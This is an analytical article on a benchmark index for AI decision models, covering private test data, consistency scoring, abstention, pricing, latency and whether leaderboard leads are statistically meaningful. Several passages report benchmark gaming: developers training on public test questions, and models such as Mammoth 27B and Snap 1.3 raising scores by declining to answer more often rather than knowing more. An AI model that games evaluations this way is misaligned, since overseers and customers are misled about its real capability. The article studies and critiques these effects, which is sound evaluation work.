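The share of private data rose from 25% in v1 to 45% in v2. In v1, all of it came from AA-Omniscience-Decision. In v2, that test's share fell to 15%, but AA-Paperclip added 30%. Artificial Analysis says it wanted the index to better reflect real-world usefulness and to guard against gaming.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. This is a realistic concern here because anyone can download Humanity's Last Exam and When2Call, so a developer could train a model on the test questions. This can also happen by accident, when copies of the questions end up in a large collection of training text. Either way, the score goes up without the model becoming more useful to a customer.

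How much this distorts rankings is less clear. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a measure of AI models' quality, then left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test questions leaking into training data). The ranking hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the distances between models changed enough to shift Zhu's estimate of the annual fall in AI prices by 0.49 log points. A few close neighbours can also swap places while the overall ranking stays almost the same. Three decision models are within a point of each other at the top of v2, so even slight contamination could have decided their order.

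Outsiders cannot check private questions, so developers and customers have to rely on the owner to find mistakes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience in October, it revised questions that were ambiguous or erroneous.

Joint scoring magnifies the effect of such errors. If 1% of the answers in AA-Paperclip's key were wrong, and the errors were scattered at random, a perfect model would pass only 86% of the documents. Haiku passed 92%, which suggests that the key is better than that. A model that answers correctly fails every document for which the key has a wrong answer, so unless Haiku repeated some of the key's mistakes, the key has errors for at most 8% of the documents. Errors in the key could therefore account for only a small part of the 37% that Drex Max failed.

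Private questions may not stay secret indefinitely either. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the documents and questions there, though not the answers. AA-Paperclip was new when v2 came out, so developers had little chance to prepare for it. With each later round of testing, more developers will have received the material, and its secrecy will depend more on their agreeing not to store it.

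A small public sample would let outsiders judge the quality of the questions without exposing the rest. Artificial Analysis already publishes an example dataset for AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. A similar sample for AA-Paperclip, perhaps 50 documents with their answers, would show developers and customers what the five decisions involve and how debatable the answers are.

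## Consistent answers and the option to decline

A model should choose the same team for the customer whose payouts have failed whether "Billing" comes first or last in the list of options, and whether it is labeled option A or option C. And if the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the message is urgent, it should give 0.1 when asked whether the message is *not* urgent.

The order of the options can easily change by accident, since a program may list them in whatever order a database returns them, and often nobody checks the answer before the software acts on it. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models with the options in different orders. They compared each model's average accuracy with a stricter figure, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. All ten models scored lower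 on the stricter figure, especially with long lists. On a test of sorting customer requests, the stricter figure for OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that fall comes from the method, which tried as many orders as there were options, so longer lists gave a model more chances to fail.

Jev can also give inconsistent answers when a question is negated. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but over 480 pairs the sum was off by 0.064 on average. In 32 pairs both probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both a statement and its opposite, or rejected both. Jev was still much more consistent than the language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose sum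 was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers read its probabilities from the first token.

Looser rewording can hurt performance more. In *TypedBench*, Jev's accuracy at detecting phishing emails fell by 23 percentage points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

### How AA-Symmetry works

AA-Symmetry has 120 base questions and 440 variations, or between three and four per question. The variations include reordered options, swapped labels and negated yes/no questions.

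Artificial Analysis gives the scoring rule on its page for v2.1 of the index. A question scores 0 if the most probable option changes between forms. Otherwise, the rule converts that option's probability *p* in each form to a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is certainty:

*s* = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*),

where *K* is the number of options. The question's score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest *s*, and the Symmetry Score expresses this on a scale from 0 to 100.

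If a question has four options and the model's confidence in its choice varies between 0.85 and 0.70, *s* varies between 0.8 and 0.6, a range of 0.2, and the score is 80. On a yes/no question, the same variation in confidence gives a range of 0.3 and a score of 70. Jev's average negation gap of 0.064 would lower the score by about 13 points.

A model loses far more points for changing its choice than for changing its confidence, so even a small shift in probability is penalized heavily on a close call. On a yes/no question, a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 0, while one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 scores 22.

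Artificial Analysis reports how often each of four models kept the same answer across all the variations in v2. The last column gives those rates as numbers of questions.

| Model | Same answer across variations | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 99% | About 1 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 91% | About 11 |
| GLiDE v1.2 | 88% | About 14 |
| Clef | 67% | About 40 |

Drex Max and GLiDE are only about four questions apart. If v2 used the same scoring rule, four questions are worth at most half a point on the index, but the two models' totals were less than a point apart.

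### Consistency without competence

Baseten's Mammoth 27B scored 96 on AA-Symmetry in v2, and its Elephant 9B scored 93. Artificial Analysis notes that these models decline to answer unusually often. They choose "I don't know" with high confidence in every form of a question, and the test counts that as consistency.

Under this rule, the score does not depend on whether an answer is right. A model that puts 0.95 on "I don't know" every time scores 100, while one that always picks the right answer from four options, with confidence between 0.75 and 0.95, scores 73.

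Liu and colleagues tested Mammoth on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions with ten possible answers and no option to decline. Between any two orderings of the options, its answers differed on an average of 11.4% of questions. So its answer changed at least once on at least 11.4% of the questions, compared with 1% on AA-Symmetry. The two tests use different questions, so the option to decline may not explain the whole gap.

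Mammoth is not a weak model, though, and some of its consistency is genuine. It averaged 77.3% on MMLU-Pro and kept 86.5% of that accuracy when it had to answer correctly in every order, the highest share among the ten models.

Developers can also make a model more consistent without further training. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) points out that a program can sort the options by their text before the model sees them, so their original order cannot affect the answer. Sorting takes almost no computation, but it does not help with negated questions, and relabelling the options could change the sorted order.

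Liu and colleagues favour a change inside the model called tree attention. Normally, a model reads the options one after another, so its reading of each can depend on those before it. With tree attention, it reads each option with the question but separately from the other options, and all the options start from the same position. Reordering the options never changed the answers of a small model trained this way, which would benefit a customer, but its average accuracy was the same as an ordinary model's, 67.9%.

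### What changed in AA-Symmetry v1.1

AA-Symmetry is the only test whose version number changed between v2 and v2.1 of the index. The other two tests labelled v1.1 already had that label in v2. Neither the launch article nor the later one on SubQ Snap 1.3 explains the revision.

The published rule makes no exception for declined questions, so a model can still earn full marks by declining with steady confidence. The revision may have made this harder. Artificial Analysis reports that Snap 1.3 leads AA-Symmetry v1.1 with 92, followed by Bison 31B with 89. If Mammoth was still on the leaderboard, it scored no more than 89, down from 96 on the first version. A change in how the test treats declining could explain such a drop, but so could harder questions or new variations.

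The consistency rates, 69% for Snap 1.3 and 91% for Drex Max on v2, are not comparable either. If 69% were the share of questions on which Snap kept the same answer, the other 31% would score 0 and its Symmetry Score could not exceed 69. Snap's newer figure must measure something stricter, perhaps whether both the choice and the confidence stayed nearly the same.

### How the Decision Score treats "I don't know"

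On the two knowledge tests, any probability a model puts on "I don't know" lowers *p* in the Decision Score. If it puts all its probability there, *p* is 0 and it scores 50, the same as escalating the question. A model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 0.

Declining therefore earns neither a reward nor a penalty. On average, a guess scores higher than declining if the model's confidence is less than twice the guess's true chance of being right.

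Take a question with five possible answers about which a model knows nothing, so that a guess has a 20% chance of being right:

| What the model does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Declines with certainty | 50 |
| Guesses with a confidence of 0.2 | 52 |
| Guesses with a confidence of 0.6 | 44 |
| Guesses with a confidence of 0.9 | 27.5 |

An honest guess earns only two points more than declining, while overconfidence can lose far more than that. On very hard questions, declining is safer for a model that poorly estimates its chances of being right.

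The wording of the option to decline also matters. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On images with thick fog, one model declined 85% of the time when the option was that the image was too unclear to decide, but only 53% of the time when it was "I don't know". Two other models hardly changed. A test with a single phrasing would partly measure how each model reacts to that wording. Artificial Analysis uses ten phrasings, which should average out some of this effect and make it harder to train a model to pick one familiar phrase.

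Adding a decline option can also affect how a model chooses among the other answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every option added to a multiple-choice question shifted Jev's odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. The decline option that v2 added to HLE-MultiChoice may therefore have changed which answers some models preferred, as well as how often they answered.

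Decision models can also decline too rarely. When *TypedBench* removed the right answer and offered "none of the above", Jev chose that option only about half the time, while four of the five open models tested almost always did.

### Snap 1.3 scores more with fewer right answers

SubQ Snap 1.3, the leader on v2.1, improved its HLE-MultiChoice score over Snap 1.2 while getting fewer questions right. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain to abstention:

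| Share of all questions | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 50% | 22% |
| Right | 9% | 2% |
| Wrong | 41% | 20% |
| Declined | 50% | 78% |

This caution could be useful to a company that has someone to pass questions to. Per 100 questions, Snap 1.3 avoided 21 mistakes and lost 7 right answers, a ratio of three to one. If the company acts on every attempted answer, the trade is worthwhile whenever a mistake does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. Most companies would probably accept that trade.

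But a model that declines more often should keep the answers it is most likely to get right, and Snap 1.3 apparently did not. Its accuracy on attempted questions fell from 18% to about 9%. If Snap 1.2 had also attempted every question that Snap 1.3 attempted, then Snap 1.2 correctly answered a quarter of the questions that Snap 1.3 newly declined. This looks more like a general shift towards declining than an improvement in identifying which questions the model can answer correctly. The evidence is weak because 2% of roughly 520 questions is only about ten right answers.

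The choice of questions may explain why both versions did worse than random guessing among five options. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading language models could already answer, so the option that looks right to a model is often wrong.

The Decision Score formula shows how a score can rise without added knowledge. Artificial Analysis does not report Snap's confidence on these questions, so the table covers two possible levels and assumes a score of 50 for every declined question.

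| Confidence in attempted answers | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 37.9 | 42.9 | 50 |

In both cases Snap 1.3 scores higher than its predecessor but lower than a model that never answers. Even the best models may score only slightly higher than such a model. *Baseten lance Bison-1 et Groundhog-1* (2026), a machine-written news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that Bison had the highest HLE-MultiChoice score in late November, at 51. Bison came only eleventh on AA-Omniscience-Decision.

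The effect on Snap 1.3's total was probably small. Its index score rose from 73 to 77. It gained 6 points on AA-Paperclip and 11 on AA-Symmetry, which account for about 1.8 and 1.7 points of the 4-point rise. The other four tests combined account for roughly half a point. But if Snap 1.3 also declined more often on AA-Symmetry, some of its gain there could have the same cause as Mammoth's high score. Artificial Analysis does not say whether it did.

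A different test design could separate the two explanations. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks each question twice, once with the right answer on the list and once with a wrong answer in its place. Declining is correct only in the second version. A model that always declines gets only the second version of each question right, while a model that knows the subject does well on both. HLE-MultiChoice has only the first version and gives 50 points for declining.

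## Cost and time per task

Drex Max v1.1 costs about a hundredth of a cent per task and takes roughly a quarter of a second. Artificial Analysis publishes both figures alongside the scores, as Cost per 1M Tasks and Time per Task.

Cost per 1M Tasks is the average cost of one task at current token prices, multiplied by one million. For the whole index, Artificial Analysis averages the costs of the six tests with the same weights it uses for the scores. An AA-Paperclip task is a whole document with its 15 questions. Time per Task is how long a model takes to complete one task.

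Companies that sell decision models charge only for input tokens, the text that the model reads. Customers of a language model also pay for output tokens, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. These are the v2 figures, with times where Artificial Analysis gives them in its launch article:

| Model | Type | Cost per 1M Tasks | Time per Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | Decision model | $14 | 56 milliseconds |
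| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | $68 | – |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Decision model | $102 | 275 milliseconds |
| Decider Flash v1.2 | Decision model | $196 | – |
| GLiDE v1.2 | Decision model | $780 | – |
| Clef | Decision model | $859 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | Language model | $1,530 | 11.34 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | Language model | $6,240 | 32.65 seconds |

Luna costs 15 times as much as Drex Max and takes about 40 times as long. Haiku costs 61 times as much and takes almost 120 times as long. Running the language models below maximum effort would probably narrow these gaps but lower their scores somewhat.

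Token prices are a poor guide to the price of a task. Zhu found that quality-adjusted AI prices per token were falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, but the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. Decision models avoid that problem because they generate no text, but customers can still pay for far more input than they expected.

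### Paying for the same document 15 times

GLiDE v1.2, from Fastino Labs, costs nearly eight times as much as Drex Max, although its price per token is only a third higher. GLiDE evaluates each question in a separate pass, and Fastino charges for the document every time, while Nace.AI charges for it once, however many questions the customer asks. An AA-Paperclip task therefore comes to about 63,000 input tokens with GLiDE and 9,000 with Drex Max.

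These token counts account for most of the published costs:

- **GLiDE:** 63,000 tokens at $0.04 per million cost $2,520 per million tasks. At a weight of 30%, that contributes $756 of the $780.
- **Drex Max:** 9,000 tokens at about $0.03 per million cost $270 per million tasks, which contributes $81 of the $102.

The other five tests account for the remaining $24 and $21. For both models, that works out at roughly 1,000 tokens per task.

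Perplexity's two models provide a second check. They cost $0.01 and $0.02 per million input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02*. Decider Flash has half the token price of Decider but costs nearly three times as much on the index, and Perplexity charges for its input again with every question. Dividing each model's index cost by its token price gives the average number of tokens that a customer pays for per task:

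| Model | Charge for the document | Price per 1M input tokens | Input tokens per index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drex Max v1.1 | Once | $0.03 | 3,400 |
| Decider v1.2 | Once | $0.02 | 3,400 |
| GLiDE v1.2 | For every question | $0.04 | 19,500 |
| Decider Flash v1.2 | For every question | $0.01 | 19,600 |

The same method gives a rough cost for other models. Google released Gemini Decision 1 three days after v2, at $0.10 per million input tokens. TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* reports that Google charges for the input once per request, and that a request can include up to 1,000 questions. At 3,400 tokens per task, a million tasks would cost about $340. Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Decision-1.1, or $0.050 to run it in Microsoft's European data zone. If Microsoft also charges for each document once, a million tasks would cost about $143 or $170.

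GLiDE processes the document 15 times, once with each question, while Drex Max processes it once with all 15 questions. GLiDE's token count is only seven times as high because both models process each question once. If a document has *d* tokens and each question, with its options, has *q*, then 15(*d* + *q*) = 63,000 for GLiDE and *d* + 15*q* = 9,000 for Drex Max, so *d* is about 3,900 and *q* about 340. The questions therefore account for more than half of the tokens a Drex Max customer pays for on this test.

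With the same lengths, the gap between the two models depends heavily on the number of questions:

| Questions per document | Drex Max, per 1M documents | GLiDE, per 1M documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $126 | $168 | 1.3 |
| 5 | $167 | $840 | 5 |
| 15 | $270 | $2,520 | 9.3 |
| 50 | $630 | $8,400 | 13.3 |

A company that asks one question about each incoming message can compare token prices alone, but one that asks 50 questions about every contract also needs to account for the billing rule.

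### The Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is both cheaper and higher-scoring. The decision models on the frontier for v2 were Celeris-1.1 Decision, Decider v1.2 and Drex Max v1.1. Luna and Haiku were also on it, with higher scores and much higher prices. GLiDE was off the frontier because Drex Max cost less and scored slightly higher.

Artificial Analysis gives no cost for Mammoth 27B, which finished third among decision models, in its article. But Mammoth must have cost at least as much as Drex Max, or it would have been on the frontier.

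Models on the frontier exclude those that cost more without scoring higher, but a buyer still has to decide how much a better score is worth. Moving from Drex Max to Luna adds about three points for an extra $1,428 per million tasks. Moving from Luna to Haiku adds about one more point for another $4,710.

The frontier also depends on which measures are used. GLiDE was ahead of Drex Max on the headline metrics, so it might have been on a frontier based on those. A frontier for speed would also look different. Artificial Analysis reports that Mammoth was 118 times faster than Luna, which puts Mammoth at about 96 milliseconds per task, nearly three times as fast as Drex Max.

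### What escalation costs

A company doesn't have to choose a single model. It can send every task to Drex Max and escalate a share *f* of them to Luna when the confidence is below its threshold. The cost in dollars per million tasks is then

102 + 1,530*f*.

If the company escalates 30% of tasks (*f* = 0.3), the total is $561, a little over a third of the price of using Luna for everything. The saving disappears only when the company escalates about 93% of tasks.

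This assumes the escalated tasks cost the same as Luna's average task. They may well cost more, because language models tend to write more reasoning for hard questions. If they cost 50% more, the total rises to about $790. The formula also assumes the company resends the whole task. Resending only the doubtful questions about a document would be cheaper.

The share that needs to be escalated varies with the work. Subramanian's two judging tests escalated 17% and 60%. At those rates, using Drex Max and Luna together would cost $362 and $1,020, respectively.

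The accuracy the company gets for its money depends on which tasks it escalates. On AA-Paperclip, escalating a random 30% of documents to Luna would raise the pass rate from Drex Max's 63% to about 70%. If Drex Max had failed every escalated document and Luna passed its usual 86% of them, the rate would be about 89%. The 89% figure is optimistic, because documents that Drex Max fails are probably harder than average for Luna too.

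Sending a task to a human reviewer costs far more. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends a minute on each task, each review costs $0.50. Reviewing 1% of a million tasks would cost $5,000, about 49 times the price of running Drex Max on all million. At that rate, the company would save money by replacing Drex Max with Haiku if this reduced the share of tasks needing review by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

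### Delay in a chain of decisions

An agent often needs the result of one decision before it can make the next, so delays add up. Smith repeats an example from Microsoft, in which an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 decisions adds two seconds to the job. Here is the same calculation with the times from the index:

| Model | One task | 20 tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | 56 milliseconds | 1.1 seconds |
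| Mammoth 27B | About 96 milliseconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 275 milliseconds | 5.5 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | 11.34 seconds | 3 minutes 47 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | 32.65 seconds | 10 minutes 53 seconds |

An agent's typical question is probably shorter than an index task, so the real delays may be smaller.

Independent questions about the same input can go into a single call. According to TrustList, Google says Gemini Decision 1 takes 150 to 250 milliseconds per call and that the time hardly changes between one question and a hundred, at least for inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. Twenty questions would therefore take at most 250 milliseconds in one call, compared with three to five seconds in consecutive separate calls.

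The value of a faster model also depends on the rest of the job. If an agent makes 20 decisions in sequence and spends five minutes writing, replacing Luna with Drex Max for the decisions cuts the total from 8 minutes 47 seconds to about 5 minutes 6 seconds. Replacing Drex Max with Celeris saves only another four seconds.

Microsoft reports a larger gain from Microsoft Discovery, its system in which agents evaluate experiments and revise their plans. Pogorelec writes that Microsoft-Decision-1 scored the results three times faster than a language model and that the whole process ran nearly four times faster. Faster scoring alone cannot explain this, because making one step three times faster cannot make the whole process more than three times faster. Microsoft also found Microsoft-Decision-1's scores 46 times more consistent, so the agents may have needed fewer rounds of replanning.

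### When a mistake costs more than the saving

Using Drex Max instead of Luna saves about 0.14 cents per task. If Drex Max makes more mistakes, even cheap ones can cancel that out:

| Extra mistakes by the cheaper model | Cost per mistake that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | $1.43 |
| 1 in 100 tasks | 14 cents |
| 1 in 10 tasks | 1.4 cents |

At the same $30 an hour, a ticket sent to the wrong team costs $0.50 if it wastes one minute of an employee's time. Drex Max is then the cheaper choice only if it makes fewer than one extra mistake in 350 tickets.

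The saving is also small unless the volume is large. Running 10,000 tasks costs $1.02 with Drex Max and $15.30 with Luna. At 10 million tasks a day, Drex Max would save about $5.2 million a year.

Decision models therefore suit large jobs in which a single mistake does little harm. For example, Xbox researchers used Microsoft-Decision-1 to sort more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback into categories, a task in which a few errors would barely change the totals. Microsoft says the model took less than a fourteenth of the time GPT-6 Sol needed, cost one two-hundredth as much, and produced results of competitive quality.

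A low price can also make it worthwhile to run checks that a company would otherwise skip. *What I've learned using decision models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the database company MotherDuck lets customers run Jev on their tables. In MotherDuck's benchmark, Jev classified 100,000 rows in 40 seconds for about 50 cents, or about $5 per million rows. The price per row is low because a table row is far shorter than an index document. One customer, the small-business lender Byzfunder, ran 120,000 bank transactions through Jev in under a minute and found competitors' loans that its existing rules had missed.

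For decisions such as approving a loan or a large payment, the model's price is trivial compared with the possible loss. Smith recommends keeping human oversight for consequential decisions and notes that decision models can inherit errors from the larger models used to train them. Escalating a decision to one of those models might therefore repeat the error at a higher price.

Speed can increase the losses from bad decisions. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* describes tests of language models in simulated high-frequency trading. The researchers made the models faster by storing their weights less precisely. Cutting a 14-billion-parameter model's response time from 1,302 to 713 milliseconds raised its daily yield from 17.2% to 26.5%. But when they cut a 7-billion-parameter model's time from 619 to 394 milliseconds, its daily loss grew from 3.3% to 12.9%. The lower precision may have caused some of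 the extra loss, since it can also make decisions worse.

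## What first place meant

When it launched v2 of the Decision Index on 8 November 2026, Artificial Analysis wrote that Drex Max v1.1 "narrowly leads among decision models". These were the scores at the top:

| Model | Type | Decision Index v2 | Headline metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | Language model | 77 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | Language model | 76 | – |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Decision model | 73 | 58 |
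| GLiDE v1.2 | Decision model | 73 | 60 |
| Mammoth 27B | Decision model | 72 | – |

Drex Max's first place is therefore specific to the index, the version, the date, the class of model and the metric. Another model can come first if any of these changes.

Artificial Analysis names Mammoth's maker as Baseten in one paragraph and Base Labs in another, which appear to be the same developer. Artificial Analysis's later article credits Bison 31B to Base Labs, while *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1* (Faisal, 2026) credits both Bison and Mammoth to Baseten.

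### Language models scored higher

Haiku and Luna beat Drex Max by three or four points, but a visitor to the leaderboard may not notice, because Artificial Analysis makes language models optional on the v2.1 page, under the label "Include language models". Leaving them out makes sense for a company that needs answers in under a second, since Luna takes about 40 times as long as Drex Max, but they may be the best models for a company that can wait.

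The gap to the best language model could also be larger than four points. The launch article gives scores for only two language models, and Anthropic sells a stronger model than Haiku. Claude Opus 5.5 tops Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which compares models by the finished work they produce.

Developers sometimes drop the words "among decision models". Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) announces that the d1.2-ultra model scored 75 on v2.1 and that no model scores higher "at any price". Both language models had scored more than 75 on v2. Either their scores fell in v2.1 or Liquid AI was counting only decision models.

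### How much a point is worth

Drex Max and GLiDE both scored 73 after rounding, so less than one point separated them. A full index point equals 3.3 points on AA-Paperclip, 6.7 points on a test weighted 15%, or 10 points on When2Call.

On AA-Symmetry, 6.7 points is equivalent to raising the scores of eight of the 120 questions from 0 to 100. On AA-Paperclip, a model that had Drex Max's pass rate and reported the same, accurate confidence for every document would need to pass about 76 more of the 1,500 documents to gain one index point.

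Chance alone can produce differences of this size. Drex Max passed 63% of the AA-Paperclip documents, and the standard error, which estimates how much that figure would typically vary between samples of 1,500 similar documents, is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,500) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, it is about 1.8 points. GLiDE passed 62%, so the one-point gap is well within the range of chance.

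The two models read the same documents, though, which allows a sharper comparison. Documents that both passed or both failed don't help to separate them. Only the documents on which they disagreed count, and the standard error of the gap depends on how many there were:

| Share of documents on which the models disagree | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points |
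| 10% | 0.8 points |
| 4% | 0.5 points |

A gap usually counts as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error. A one-point gap would meet that standard only if Drex Max and GLiDE disagreed on no more than about 4% of documents. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 47%. The real figure is probably in between, because some documents are hard for every model, but 4% would be remarkably low for models from different companies.

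The standard error of the whole index can also be roughly estimated. AA-Symmetry contributes a lot of uncertainty because it has so few questions. If Drex Max scored 0 on the 11 or so questions where its answer changed and about 90 on the others, the standard error is about 2.4 points on that test, or 0.36 points on the index. AA-Paperclip contributes about 0.24 points. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for one model's index score and 0.6 points for the gap between two models.

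The other four tests would raise these figures a little, and comparing the models question by question would lower them. Either way, the lead over GLiDE could easily be due to chance, and the lead over Mammoth is doubtful too. The language models' lead of three or four points is too large to be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis gives no margin of error for the Decision Index in its launch article or in its December article on SubQ Snap 1.3. It does publish confidence intervals on the GDPval-AA leaderboard. Adding them to the Decision Index would show readers which places are effectively tied.

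### GLiDE led on accuracy

On the headline metrics, which ignore confidence, GLiDE beat Drex Max 60 to 58. Drex Max passed slightly more documents on AA-Paperclip, so GLiDE must have led by an average of about three points across the other five tests.

Drex Max made up the difference with more accurate confidence estimates. Where the headline metric is plain accuracy, a drop of two percentage points in accuracy lowers the Decision Score by one point. Lowering the Brier score by 0.02 offsets that loss.

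As with Clef and Celeris, a company that acts on every answer would prefer the more accurate model, which here is GLiDE, while one that escalates doubtful cases would benefit from Drex Max's more reliable confidence estimates.

Confidence also separates the later leaders. On v2.1, Artificial Analysis gives 64 on the headline metrics to both Snap 1.3 and Liquid AI's d1.3-ultra, and 63 to Bison 31B, although Snap 1.3 is first on the index.

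### Other benchmarks have other leaders

JevBench, an earlier benchmark for decision models, shows how much the ranking depends on what an index counts. Benchmark Heaven gives equal weight to intelligence, calibration, speed and cost, and combines them with a geometric mean (the four scores multiplied together, then the fourth root). One weak score therefore pulls down the total sharply. In September, Jev 1.13.0 came first with 75.4:

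| Model | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | JevBench Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 |

Luna, an earlier version of the language model that beat Drex Max, was ahead of Jev on intelligence and calibration but finished eleventh, mainly because of its price. The Decision Index reports cost and time separately from its score, which helps language models reach the top. A combined score like JevBench's would probably have placed Drex Max clearly ahead of GLiDE.

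The index also doesn't cover every decision model. EconoTimes reported that Ant Digital Technologies' 27-billion-parameter model came first in a comparison across 23 open-source benchmarks in October, ahead of Jev 1.13.0, Microsoft-Decision-1 and a version of GLiDE. Ant is not among the thirteen companies on the v2.1 charts, so the index doesn't compare its model with Drex Max.

### Eight days in first place

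Drex Max led the current version of the index for eight days at most. By 7 December, four other models had held first place:

| Date | Leading decision model | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | Drex Max v1.1 | 73 | v2 |
| 16 November | Liquid AI d1.2-ultra | 75 | v2.1 |
| 20 November | Bison 31B | 76 | v2.1 |
| 27 November | Liquid AI d1.3-ultra | 76 | v2.1 |
| 7 December | SubQ Snap 1.3 | 77 | v2.1 |

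Drex Max's 73 and Snap 1.3's 77 cannot be compared directly because they come from different versions of the index, v2 and v2.1. For the same reason, Snap's 77 does not show that it has caught up with Haiku, which scored 77 on v2.

Liquid AI's older d1-ultra scored 65 in October, when v1 of the index was current, and 71 on v2.1, according to Le Fil IA's *Liquid AI lance d1.2 et d1.2-ultra* (2026). The higher score is not evidence of a better model, because v1 scores are not comparable with later ones.

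The same article, a machine-written summary of a news report, puts Drex Max at 73 on v2.1, tied with GLiDE v1.2 and Snap 1.2. Liquid AI's post supports that figure, since it describes d1.2-ultra's 75 as two points above the previous best. Mammoth scored 71, according to Le Fil IA's article on Bison.

The three models that led v2 are in much the same order on v2.1, it seems, with Drex Max and GLiDE still tied when scores are rounded to whole numbers. Drex Max lost first place to a newer model, d1.2-ultra, and the index revision may have had little to do with it. But the rounded scores do not show which of the three models that scored 73 was ahead on v2.1 before d1.2-ultra arrived.

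By 7 December, Snap 1.3, d1.3-ultra, Bison and d1.2-ultra all had scores above 73, so Drex Max could be no higher than fifth unless its score had changed or Artificial Analysis had removed an older model. Fifth is still a high place in a growing field. Faisal counts 19 ranked models on 22 November, and Blanco (2026), in *Liquid AI d1.3-ultra*, counts 27 decision models on 28 November.

The later leads were narrow too. 商傳媒's *Liquid AI發表新模型d1.3-ultra 登頂第三方決策基準測試* (2026) gives d1.3-ultra's score as 76.43 and Bison's as 75.88. Snap 1.3's score rounds to 77, so its lead over d1.3-ultra was between about 0.07 and 1.07 points.

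d1.3-ultra ranked above Bison because of one test, AA-Omniscience-Decision, on which it scored 66.25 to Bison's 60. That difference is worth about 0.9 points on the index, more than d1.3-ultra's overall lead of 0.55. Bison was ahead by about 0.4 points on the other five tests combined, and had led four of the six tests when it came out.

A company might still choose Bison for work where a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. 商傳媒 reports that d1.3-ultra is less likely than its predecessor to decline or escalate uncertain knowledge questions, whereas Baseten designed Bison to report when it cannot confirm an answer.

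### What counts in Drex Max's favour

An outside firm ran the tests and Nace.AI did not choose the benchmarks, so the result is stronger evidence than most of what developers publish about their own models. Liquid AI, for example, reports a calibration error of 0.8 percentage points for d1.2-ultra, compared with 2.7 for Jev 1.14 and 7.2 for GPT-6 Luna. That comparison covers 22,505 questions, but Liquid AI chose the benchmarks and ran them itself.

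Drex Max also had the highest pass rate of any decision model on AA-Paperclip, whose private questions were new to every developer. Its lead over GLiDE was tiny. But the next model, Decider v1.2, passed 55% of documents, eight points fewer than Drex Max, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Drex Max finished ahead of Mammoth without needing an unusually high consistency score. Mammoth scored 96 on AA-Symmetry, partly because it declined to answer so often. If v2 used the published scoring rule, Drex Max could have scored no more than 91, because its answer changed on 9% of the questions. Without AA-Symmetry, Drex Max would average at least 69.8 and Mammoth about 67.8, widening the lead from about one point to two or more.

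Some customers may also prefer Drex Max to the models that overtook it. Le Fil IA reports that Drex Max accepts up to 262,144 tokens of input, four times the limit for the higher-scoring d1.2-ultra. A company could submit very long contracts whole to Drex Max but would have to split them for d1.2-ultra.

Price makes the tie with GLiDE more favorable to Drex Max, which matched GLiDE's score at about an eighth of the cost. A different sample of documents would be unlikely to reverse a price difference that large. GLiDE's two-point lead on the headline metrics could still justify the higher price for a company that loses a lot of money on each wrong answer.

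## How far the index measures decisions in agent workflows

In an agent workflow, a program chooses at each step whether to call a tool, retry a failed step, ask the user for something, hand the job to a person or stop. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on the decision model of the same name, gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged. The agent can refund the order, replace it, escalate it or ask for more information, and the ideal output gives these options probabilities of 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04.

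Choices from a fixed list are common in agent workflows. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 17,865 decision points in 1,072 public "skills" (written instructions for agents). About 65% were choices from a list, 21% were mechanical enough for ordinary code, and 14% needed open-ended writing.

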